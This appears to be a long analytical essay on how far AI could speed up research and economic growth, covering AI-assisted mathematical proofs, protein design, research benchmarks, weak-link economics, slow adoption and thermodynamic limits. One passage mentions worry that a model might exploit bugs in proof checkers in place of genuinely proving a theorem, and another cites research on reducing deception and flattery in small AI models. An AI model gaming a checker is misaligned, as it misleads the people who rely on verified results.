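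The original announcement of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture still credits a person, Akhil Mathew, with asking the question, and credits the AI with the work that led to the function, as Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They checked the result independently with proof-checking software.

OpenAI then solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Its model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that people had solved only one of the seven before.

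The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 a staff member at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a week before the release, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035.

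Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof with Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. By then, volunteers had used two separate tools to confirm that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and had run several independently written checkers on it. One checker took only about 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

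People had to build those tools first. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some users worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had just written a checker that has been proved never to accept a false proof.

Alpöge describes a division of labour that fits Jones's model well. He chose two ideas to combine and found the right setting to try them in, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the advances behind the proof covers less than six weeks.

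People have yet to understand the proof. Alpöge has not published a readable version, and he says in Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that it is 60,000 pages long. Many mathematicians value proofs mainly for what they teach. Alpöge expects others to simplify this one greatly, and AI may help them, but people will still have to understand it themselves.

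How much AI has sped up mathematics depends on whether the goal is to prove theorems or for people to understand them. AI already does most of the work of finding proofs for some of the hardest problems, but the time people need to read and absorb a proof could become the main limit on understanding. Growth in output depends more on proving theorems, because an engineer who needs to know only whether a statement is true can use a checked proof without understanding it.

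None of this measures the pace of mathematics as a whole. The famous successes are a poor guide to how often AI fails, and some parts of mathematics may suit it better than others. But AI's progress from small improvements to the Riemann hypothesis in about 18 months is strong evidence that intelligence was the scarce input in mathematics.

Software has similar advantages because developers can test most of their work on a computer. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI translated Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language in under two weeks.

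### Biology

In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a task for which biologists had previously relied on specialised models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and select candidates.

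About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature, so a laboratory has to make and test about nine designs for each one that works. If better AI raised the success rate to 50 percent, the laboratory would need to test two. Even if every design worked, it would still have to test one, so better designs could cut the testing by at most a factor of about nine.

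Binding is also an early step. Jones describes how cancer researchers first identify a harmful mutation and work out how the protein involved behaves, often with electron microscopes and other expensive instruments. They then look for a compound that disrupts the process strongly enough without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. With σ at 0.5, a drug programme that spent 10 percent of its budget on protein design would go about 1.2 times as fast if AI made that design free.

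AI can help with many of the other steps too. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for 6 of a medical scientist's 14 main tasks. If all 14 tasks cost the same and AI did those 6 perfectly, medical research would go about twice as fast with today's equipment, and about seven times as fast if all the equipment were perfect as well. Both figures are below Amodei's estimate of at least tenfold. A tenfold speedup would require robots that can do laboratory work, or computer models good enough to replace many experiments.

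### Tests on longer research tasks

Some researchers have tested AI on work common to most fields, such as writing code, analysing data and drawing conclusions. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reports that time horizons on its mostly software tasks have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

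If that pace continued, by late 2028 AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a full working year. But these are tasks whose answers a computer can check, and the model fails half of them. Failures matter little when checking is easy, since one can run the model again, but a mistake matters a lot if nobody notices it until an expensive experiment goes wrong. However, METR found that models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

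Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

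These results are compatible with METR's. A model can finish a long task correctly and still produce a report that no manager would publish. Epoch AI's staff graded the reports by hand, however, and may prefer work that resembles their own. A report that isn't good enough to publish can also save an employee most of a day if its faults are easy to fix.

Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, tries to separate the quality of a paper's ideas from the quality of its execution. Li compares 912 economics papers that AI systems produced without human help with 41 papers by people in two leading journals. The human papers scored higher on average, by 2.2 standard deviations for ideas and 0.9 for execution, and Li attributes 71 percent of the overall gap to ideas. The AI papers were as good as the human ones at checking whether their results were robust. Only seven AI papers beat the typical human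 paper on both ideas and execution.

The comparison is harsh on AI because top journals had already selected the human papers, while the AI papers had not been filtered this way. AI models also did the judging, and those that scored the ideas had learned from past publication decisions, so they may favor whatever editors tend to like. Some of the lack of originality may come from the project's designers having the system search for policy changes to study. This helps explain why 74 percent of the AI papers used the same statistical method, compared with 24 percent of the human papers.

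AI does much better when it can test its own ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small AI models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

AI models do worse at judging an idea before anyone has tried it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other people. With only 92 pairs, that 60 percent is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent that guessing would give. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored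 below it.

### Whether the remaining bottlenecks will last

The TASTE results are the best evidence that choosing research questions could remain a human task for some time. Models became much better at mathematics and programming in the second half of 2026, but the newer ones were no better at choosing research questions. This is probably because developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, while it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking. Experts also disagree with each other on the answers, so it is hard to say what a perfect score would mean.

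However, Alpöge had a proof three months after Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lists of what AI cannot do go out of date quickly, and a test with 92 pairs is weak evidence of what AI will be unable to do in 2030.

AI may also manage without good judgment in fields where experiments are cheap. The agents at Anthropic did not need to know in advance which methods would work, because they could test them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. If each test costs a dollar of computing power, it can test them all. If each test costs $1 million and the laboratory can afford only 20, choosing at random will usually miss all the good ideas, so a researcher who can recognise promising ones is extremely valuable. Judgment and experiments are therefore partly the same bottleneck, because cheaper experiments reduce the need for judgment, and better judgment reduces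 the number of experiments needed.

This makes automating AI research more promising, as long as small experiments give reliable answers. It helps less in medicine or particle physics, where each test is expensive and, as Rescher argued, each new generation of instruments usually costs more than the last.

Research could still speed up greatly if people kept choosing the questions. If choosing them made up 10 percent of what researchers now do and AI did the rest, the limits in Jones's model would be 6.25 with today's equipment and 225 with perfect equipment. So the cost of equipment could matter far more than the need for human judgment.

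But the human share may not shrink that far, because new tools create new work. The economist Bronwyn Hall, whose comments Jones discusses, points out that computers transformed particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important tasks. The Riemann proof likewise left mathematicians with millions of lines to check and explain. Computers took over the checking within a day, which suggests that AI can do some of the new work too.

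Experiments are likely to remain a bottleneck for longer than in Jones's model, partly because the model includes the cost of research but not the time it takes. In the model, a team that saves on salaries can speed up progress by spending the savings on more experiments. But extra money cannot shorten a trial that must follow patients for years to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Researchers can sometimes use a faster measurement instead, such as cholesterol levels, but they first need long trials to show that it predicts what happens to patients.

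## Why faster discovery may not raise output as fast

Even if AI made every field of research ten times as fast, the economy would grow ten times as fast only if the discoveries improved everything people buy and companies used them without delay. Growth can lag even when research goes well, and Fort and colleagues suspect this has happened since the 1990s.

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in detail that weak links will hold back an AI boom. Their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), measures how much automation has added to US growth and uses the results to project the effects of AI. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed between versions. In the version of 29 March 2026, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, so tasks can barely substitute for one another.

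### How much infinitely good AI would add

Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026) uses the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate weak links. In 1986, cold weather made some of its rubber seals brittle, and the shuttle exploded regardless of how good its other parts were.

Production is rarely that fragile, but the same logic applies. Let Y be total output and Y_i the amount of task i that people or machines perform. When σ is below one, the standard formula for combining tasks is

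Y^(−p) = sum of α_i·Y_i^(−p), with p = (1−σ)/σ,

where α_i is the weight of each task. A scarce task contributes a large term to the sum, and the term shrinks as the task becomes more plentiful. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of total costs. Now suppose that tasks with a combined cost share of s become infinitely productive. Their terms fall to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Solving for Y gives

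new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would therefore raise output by only 0.9 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and if half of that pays for cognitive tasks, s is one third. Infinitely productive AI would then raise output by about 19 percent (their figure is 18). Spread over ten years, this one-off gain would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth.

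The formula holds the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves out anything that people who used to do cognitive work would produce after AI takes over. But many of them would do other work. Amodei said in May 2026 that if AI does 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent", a remark quoted in *The Last Ten Per Cent* by the economist Joshua Gans. A lawyer who no longer has to review documents, for example, can spend more time with clients.

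The last column of the table shows the gain if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as in their old jobs.

| σ | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work, displaced workers idle | Infinite cognitive work, displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

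The last column is too optimistic because a tax lawyer cannot quickly become an equally good electrician, and a new electrician needs tools. But the column shows that the 19 percent figure depends as much on what happens to displaced workers as on weak links. A gain of 78 percent within a decade would add about 6 percentage points to annual growth.

Charles Jones also arrives at 19 percent in his essay, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. But he assumes that AI replaces half of all inputs, not a third, which gives 19 percent only if σ is 0.2. A later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper does use 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*. In slides from January, they had used 0.5. At that value, replacing half of all inputs would double output.

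Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low σ comes partly from studies of how easily machines replace workers. One review of these studies suggests an average elasticity of 0.3, and two newer studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates include the effect of businesses automating more tasks.

They also look at what businesses pay for computing. The share of US income that goes to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought enough more of it to raise that share. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years but weaker evidence about AI that can do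 most office jobs.

### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead,

where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks as well as all other gains, and the lead is how much faster machines improve than people. In US private business since 1950, the baseline has been about −0.1 percent a year, capital's share 35 percent and the lead 3.6 percentage points, which together give productivity growth of about 1.2 percent.

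A company that replaces a worker with a machine gains nothing at first, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later because the machine keeps improving, while the worker would not have. An AI system that is only slightly cheaper than a human worker would add little to output in its first year, even if it took over many jobs.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did would have kept getting cheaper, until further improvements hardly mattered.

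Nobody kept records of which tasks were automated in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the main weakness in their results. If the true rate were half as high, machines' rate of improvement could exceed people's by as little as 0.1 percentage points, and the data would no longer show a large gap. The idea that growth depends on automating new tasks is plausible for other reasons, but the reliability of the 87 percent figure depends on how accurately ChatGPT described industrial history.

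### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described a similar mechanism in the 1960s. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Workers elsewhere have become far more productive and better paid, so concert halls must pay musicians more to keep them from leaving for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call *Baumol's cost disease*.

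It slows growth because more and more spending goes to the activities that improve least. Suppose people spend half their money on goods whose makers become 10 percent more productive each year and half on services whose providers never improve. With σ at 0.3, the economy grows as follows:

| Year | Share of spending on the improving goods | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.3% |
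| 20 | 20% | 2% |
| 40 | 6% | 0.6% |

The factories improve as fast in year 40 as in year 0, but their products have become so cheap that further progress saves people very little. If AI sped up discovery in only some industries, growth would jump and then fade in the same way.

Rising wages in services also make automating them more profitable, which partly offsets Baumol's cost disease. The outcome depends on whether machines take over the activities where productivity grows slowly before most of people's spending goes to those activities.

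### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy that spends part of its output on research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the simulation, ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, and people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of automation in private business since 1950. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have.

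| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | explosion, but not within 75 years | infinite income before 2060 |

If past patterns continue, people in 2060 will be only 13 percent richer than they would have been with steady growth. Even in the fast simulation, growth takes well over a decade to reach the 20 or 30 percent that counts as explosive. The later version that Bayesian Investor discusses is somewhat faster, with growth reaching 13 percent by 2040.

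Growth in the fast simulation begins at more than twice the real rate because the simulation assumes that machines outside the computer industry improve faster than they have so far. The simulation is best read as showing how an explosion might unfold once AI has spread to every industry. If that spread took time, the dates would be later.

In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones also considers the gloomier possibility that AI only keeps growth from falling below 2 percent for a while longer, as electricity and the internet may have done. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

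### Permanent weak links or an explosion

In the model, if people must always do even a few tasks, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. Growth explodes if machines can do every task, because an economy can then keep multiplying its machines.

There is also a middle case, in which the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth then depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

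Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + x/(1−σ)) / output growth,

where x is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. If Φ is above 1, automation pays for ever more automation and growth explodes. For the computer industry, x is about 4 and Φ is about 2. For private business, x is 1.7 and Φ is 0.95.

With Φ at 0.95 and the population growing by 1 percent a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19 percent a year, though the economy would take a very long time to get there. If machines took over 1.9 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7, Φ would exceed 1. ChatGPT's estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish these two rates. In the January slides, with σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.4. So the model gives little reason to believe that weak links prevent an explosion in the long run. Its more reliable result is that growth accelerates slowly as long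 as automation is slow.

A few permanent weak links would not rule out a long burst of explosive growth either. Suppose people must always do tasks that make up 5 percent of today's costs, and machines become infinitely good at the rest. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would rise about 3.6-fold, again with the displaced workers idle. If all the displaced workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as useful there, output would rise about 72-fold. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would take about 16 years to grow that much.

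*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification will be the final weak link, because someone has to check what AI has done. Even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the paper argues, human oversight of the remaining 1 percent prevents a singularity. That may be true, but by the same optimistic calculation, output could rise about 700-fold first.

It also matters whether the tasks that stay human are essential to growth. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building or playing professional sport. A shortage of electricians may well hold back the construction of power stations and data centres, but growth does not depend on professional sport. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which machines eventually do every task that growth depends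 on. Output then grows along with computing power, even if people still do other work.

### Whether AI will automate faster than earlier machines

Davidson and colleagues found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, while capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows at roughly the rate at which people themselves improve plus x/(1−σ), where x is the share of remaining tasks automated each year and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.3, growth of 20 percent a year would require machines to take over about 12 percent of the remaining tasks every year. That is seven times the historical rate and three times the rate in the computer industry. After ten years, people would be doing less than a third of the tasks they do now.

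Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Once machines do the remaining human tasks, a shortage of labour no longer limits growth, whatever the value of σ. The post attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to when such robots will arrive.

This is a fair account of the disagreement, but the 2030 date has much less support. Bayesian Investor extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks and assumes that physical tasks will follow, with only fairly ordinary engineering problems left to solve. The history of self-driving cars suggests that such problems can take a long time. Charles Jones points out that these cars have taken more than 20 years since a famous race for driverless vehicles in 2005. However, the data behind Jones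 and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show a recent change in the pace of automation.

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a broader complaint about the January version of the model, which is that nothing in it is specific to AI. He suggests several changes:

- Companies could aim research at the bottlenecks. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task, but a company that spends most of its money on one slow task has a strong reason to look for ideas about that task.
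- AI research could have its own feedback loop. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot describe AI that improves itself faster than other technologies improve.
- AI could make research itself more efficient, by reducing duplicated effort or helping scientists build on earlier work. The model keeps these parameters at their past values.
- Companies could invest in digital workers, whose number would grow much faster than the human workforce.

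The first suggestion seems the strongest, because the more a weak link costs, the more an inventor can earn by fixing it. *Data-Driven Automation* supports it in theory. In its model, when tasks complement each other, more capital goes to the tasks with the least data, so those tasks catch up and the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's cost disease. But money cannot fix every weak link quickly. Hospitals and schools have had good reasons to cut labour costs for decades, without much success.

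Digital workers would change less than it seems, because machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already fully replace people at any task they are good enough to do. Digital workers would make a big difference only if they could take over many new tasks at once. Coey acknowledges that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Some of the gains may also be missing from GDP. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites an argument by the economists Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that national accounts may understate what AI contributes when it saves time, improves quality or produces things that markets price badly. For example, an office worker who writes a better report in half the time may not raise the employer's revenue. Conversable Economist adds that a few more decades of healthy life could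 matter more to people than faster growth. These are good reasons not to judge AI by GDP alone, but they do not remove weak links such as a shortage of electricians.

### More code, but few extra releases

Programmers adopted AI early, so software is a good place to look for weak links now. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

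Writing code is only one part of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review and test the code, and support users. With σ at 0.3, a 180 percent increase in coding would raise releases by 30 percent if coding made up about half the cost of a release. With σ at 0.5, coding's share would have to be about 36 percent for the same result. Both shares are believable, so the finding fits the theory, but the calculation is rough because 180 percent is the top of a range.

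There are other possible explanations. Programmers may use AI to write longer code for the same purpose, in which case coding activity overstates what they have achieved. Each release may contain more improvements than before. Companies may also need time to reorganise their testing and reviewing, and AI can help with both. Downloads have responded weakly, which is harder for AI to fix because they may be limited by how much new software people want or have time to try.

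### Slow adoption and regulation

New technologies have usually taken decades to change the economy. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920. Intel's first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but companies still sold only 20 million personal computers in 1990. Steam engines added 0.2 percent a year to productivity growth for 20 years and then 0.38 percent a year for another 20.

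Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* predicts that any lasting effects of today's AI will take years to appear in output data, because businesses first have to change how they work. AI has one large advantage over electricity because it reaches customers through computers and networks they already have, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and often rearrange the whole building.

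Cost can also slow adoption. Suppose a company must spend $100,000 to adapt an AI system to inspect its products, and the system saves $1 per inspection. A factory that inspects a million products a year recovers the money in about five weeks, while a workshop that inspects 5,000 needs 20 years. *AI and Scale* (2026) builds a model around such fixed costs and applies it to computer vision. It projects that automation will reach 23 percent of US firms by 2035, and that these firms, most of them large, will employ 60 percent of workers. General-purpose AI that needs little adaptation could spread faster.

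A delay in adoption is less of a problem for explosive growth than a limit on how much change an economy can absorb. If every discovery takes 20 years to spread, but any number can spread at once, a tenfold increase in discoveries eventually produces a tenfold increase in improvements, and explosive growth arrives 20 years late. But if companies can reorganise only once every few years, or customers will try only a few new products a year, the extra discoveries go unused.

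The same distinction applies to Cowen's argument that institutions and laws will hold AI back. Suppose AI multiplies the number of promising drugs by ten. If a regulator takes eight years to approve each drug but can hire enough staff to review all of them, patients get ten times as many new drugs after eight years. If the regulator can review only 50 drugs a year, AI can help choose better drugs to review but can't increase the number reviewed. Cowen's argument is strongest where institutions have a fixed capacity, as courts, planning authorities and legislatures often do.

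Institutions can expand or change their rules, and the potential gains from AI give them a reason to. A country that allowed automated factories or faster drug trials might also pull ahead of its neighbours, as Britain did during the Industrial Revolution. But people who lose from automation can vote against it, and licensing rules can protect their jobs long after machines could do them.

Weak links could also strengthen the case for regulation. Charles Jones argues that they delay AI's benefits, because machines must take over most tasks before growth speeds up, but may bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link. Someone could use AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory while most of the economy still depended on human work. Voters who saw such an attack before much growth might well demand limits on AI.

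## Energy, heat and materials

Governments can change laws that slow growth down, but not the laws of physics. In August 2025 the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argued from physics, in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, that AI cannot make economic growth explode. His argument has five steps:

1. Computing uses energy and gives off heat.
2. Real computers cannot reach the theoretical minimum, even in principle.
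3. When computers become more efficient, people use them more, so total energy use rises.
4. AI cannot escape this by optimising itself, because finding the best design is probably a problem that no computer can solve.
5. Faster growth means replacing products sooner, which uses more materials.

The first three steps are largely correct, but the fourth is weak. Even if all five were true, they would show only that growth must stop at some point, and it could still be explosive for years before then.

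### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit, the smallest unit of information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The computer's entropy, or disorder, falls, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of its surroundings to rise by at least as much. The computer therefore has to release heat of at least

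E = k·T·ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, as Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, calculate. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough to erase 350 billion billion bits.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound. The table compares the bound with typical energy use from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

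| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at the bound | 2.9 × 10^−21 | 1 |
| Switching a logic gate | 10^−16 to 10^−13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10^−13 | 200 million |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 × 10^−12 | 1.7 billion |

Most of the waste comes from moving information. A single transistor, without its wiring, is much closer to the bound. *Extra cost of erasure due to quantum lifetime broadening* (2024) puts its switching energy at hundreds of times k·T, which is a few hundred to about a thousand times the bound.

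Cooling the computer does not save energy. At 0.015 kelvin, a typical temperature for a quantum computer, the bound is 20,000 times lower, but a perfect refrigerator would need about 20,000 joules to pump each joule of heat back up to room temperature. Quantum computers can still solve some problems in far fewer steps, so *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from the energy needed for cooling that they offer no way around the limit.

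### How close real chips could get

Herrmann-Pillath is right that real computers cannot reach the bound, because they would have to work infinitely slowly and without any restrictions on their design. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call the bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". Stochastic thermodynamics is the physics of systems that change quickly and are far from equilibrium. It shows that a computer must give off extra heat if it has to finish by a deadline, or if a clock makes it repeat the same physical process in every cycle. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports experiments in which ordinary memory cells did not reach the bound even with practically unlimited time to erase a bit.

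The newer theory also helps designers find where circuits waste energy. In *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) compare two circuits that check whether n inputs are all 1. One checks the inputs one after another, and its extra heat stays below a fixed amount however many inputs there are. The other combines them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which is much faster but produces extra heat in proportion to n. Speed therefore takes extra energy, but a good design can sometimes avoid the waste altogether. They also describe a circuit that can in principle sort a list without any extra heat.

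Ho and colleagues estimate that today's type of chip could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, though the figure could easily be five times higher or lower. In a report on energy and AI, the International Energy Agency (IEA) finds that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen by 30 to 40 percent a year, though IEA (2026) notes that the gains are slowing. At 30 to 40 percent a year, chips would reach the 200-fold improvement by about 2040. Going further would require a different kind of chip, such as a *reversible* one, which recovers most of the energy that today's chips lose as heat. Prototypes exist but are not ready for widespread use.

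Better software can also save energy by reducing the number of operations. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that a language model uses about 1.8 joules to produce one token, a piece of text a few letters long. This is 5 × 10^19 times Landauer's minimum for erasing the information in the token, largely because producing it takes about a trillion operations. Landauer's bound applies to each erased bit and does not determine how many operations a useful answer requires. Herrmann-Pillath has a "hunch" that large language models are especially wasteful, which would mean they also have especially large room for improvement.

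### Gödel and the perfect computer

Herrmann-Pillath thinks that finding the most efficient design for a computer is probably a non-computable problem, meaning that no program, including an AI, could solve it in every case, however long it ran. Condon and colleagues studied a narrower version, in which the circuit is fixed and the task is to choose the gates that waste the least heat. They proved it is *PP-complete*. Computer scientists believe that large problems of this kind take impractically long to solve exactly, but a computer can solve them given enough time. A fast algorithm can also get within a small fixed amount of the right answer, though getting within a fixed percentage is much harder.

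Finding the best of all possible computers and programs is a much broader problem, and Herrmann-Pillath may be right that nobody can compute the answer. For example, no program can find the shortest possible program for every task. But engineers have always made better chips without first finding the best possible one.

He also argues that an AI testing other AI systems must be more complex than they are and must include itself in the test. He cites the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a computer could list the axioms. This may mean that an AI could never prove its own design is the best. But it could still measure how much electricity its successor uses on a thousand tasks, and the meter would be far simpler than either system. This step therefore does little to support his conclusion.

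### Why greater efficiency can raise energy use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's more efficient steam engine had increased Britain's use of coal, because it made steam power worthwhile in industries that had never used it. Economists call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency a *rebound effect*, and they call it the *Jevons paradox* when total use rises, as it did with coal.

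AI seems to be another example. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. These figures imply about 15 times as much AI work, measured in tasks of the same difficulty. Some of this increase comes from harder tasks, since an AI agent or video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query.

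Herrmann-Pillath is therefore right that efficiency is unlikely to reduce AI's energy use. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because the rebound happens when people get more work out of their computers. If energy use rises by half while the work done rises 15-fold, energy has become less of an obstacle to AI. The rebound is a serious problem for the climate if the electricity comes from fossil fuels. A follow-up, *Towards a Pragmatist Thermodynamics of Technosphere Evolution* (technosphere.blog, 2025), proposes designing technology for sustainability instead of efficiency.

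### How far away the planet's limits are

The world uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). Sunlight strikes the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, more than 8,000 times as much. According to Discover Magazine, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that we are too far from such limits for them to hold back growth in the foreseeable future.

This is a good reply at today's growth rates, but explosive growth would reach the limits quickly. The table assumes that energy use grows as fast as output. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the last column shows that heat averaged over the Earth's surface.

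| Increase in output and energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Share of sunlight striking Earth | Heat per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 78 | 9 | 0.12% | 0.4 watts |
| 100-fold | 156 | 18 | 1.2% | 4 watts |
| 1,000-fold | 234 | 26 | 12% | 39 watts |

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 watts of heat per square metre. After 18 years of 30 percent annual growth, waste heat alone could warm the planet about as much as that doubling. After 26 years the effect would be ten times as large, and much of the Earth would probably become uninhabitable.

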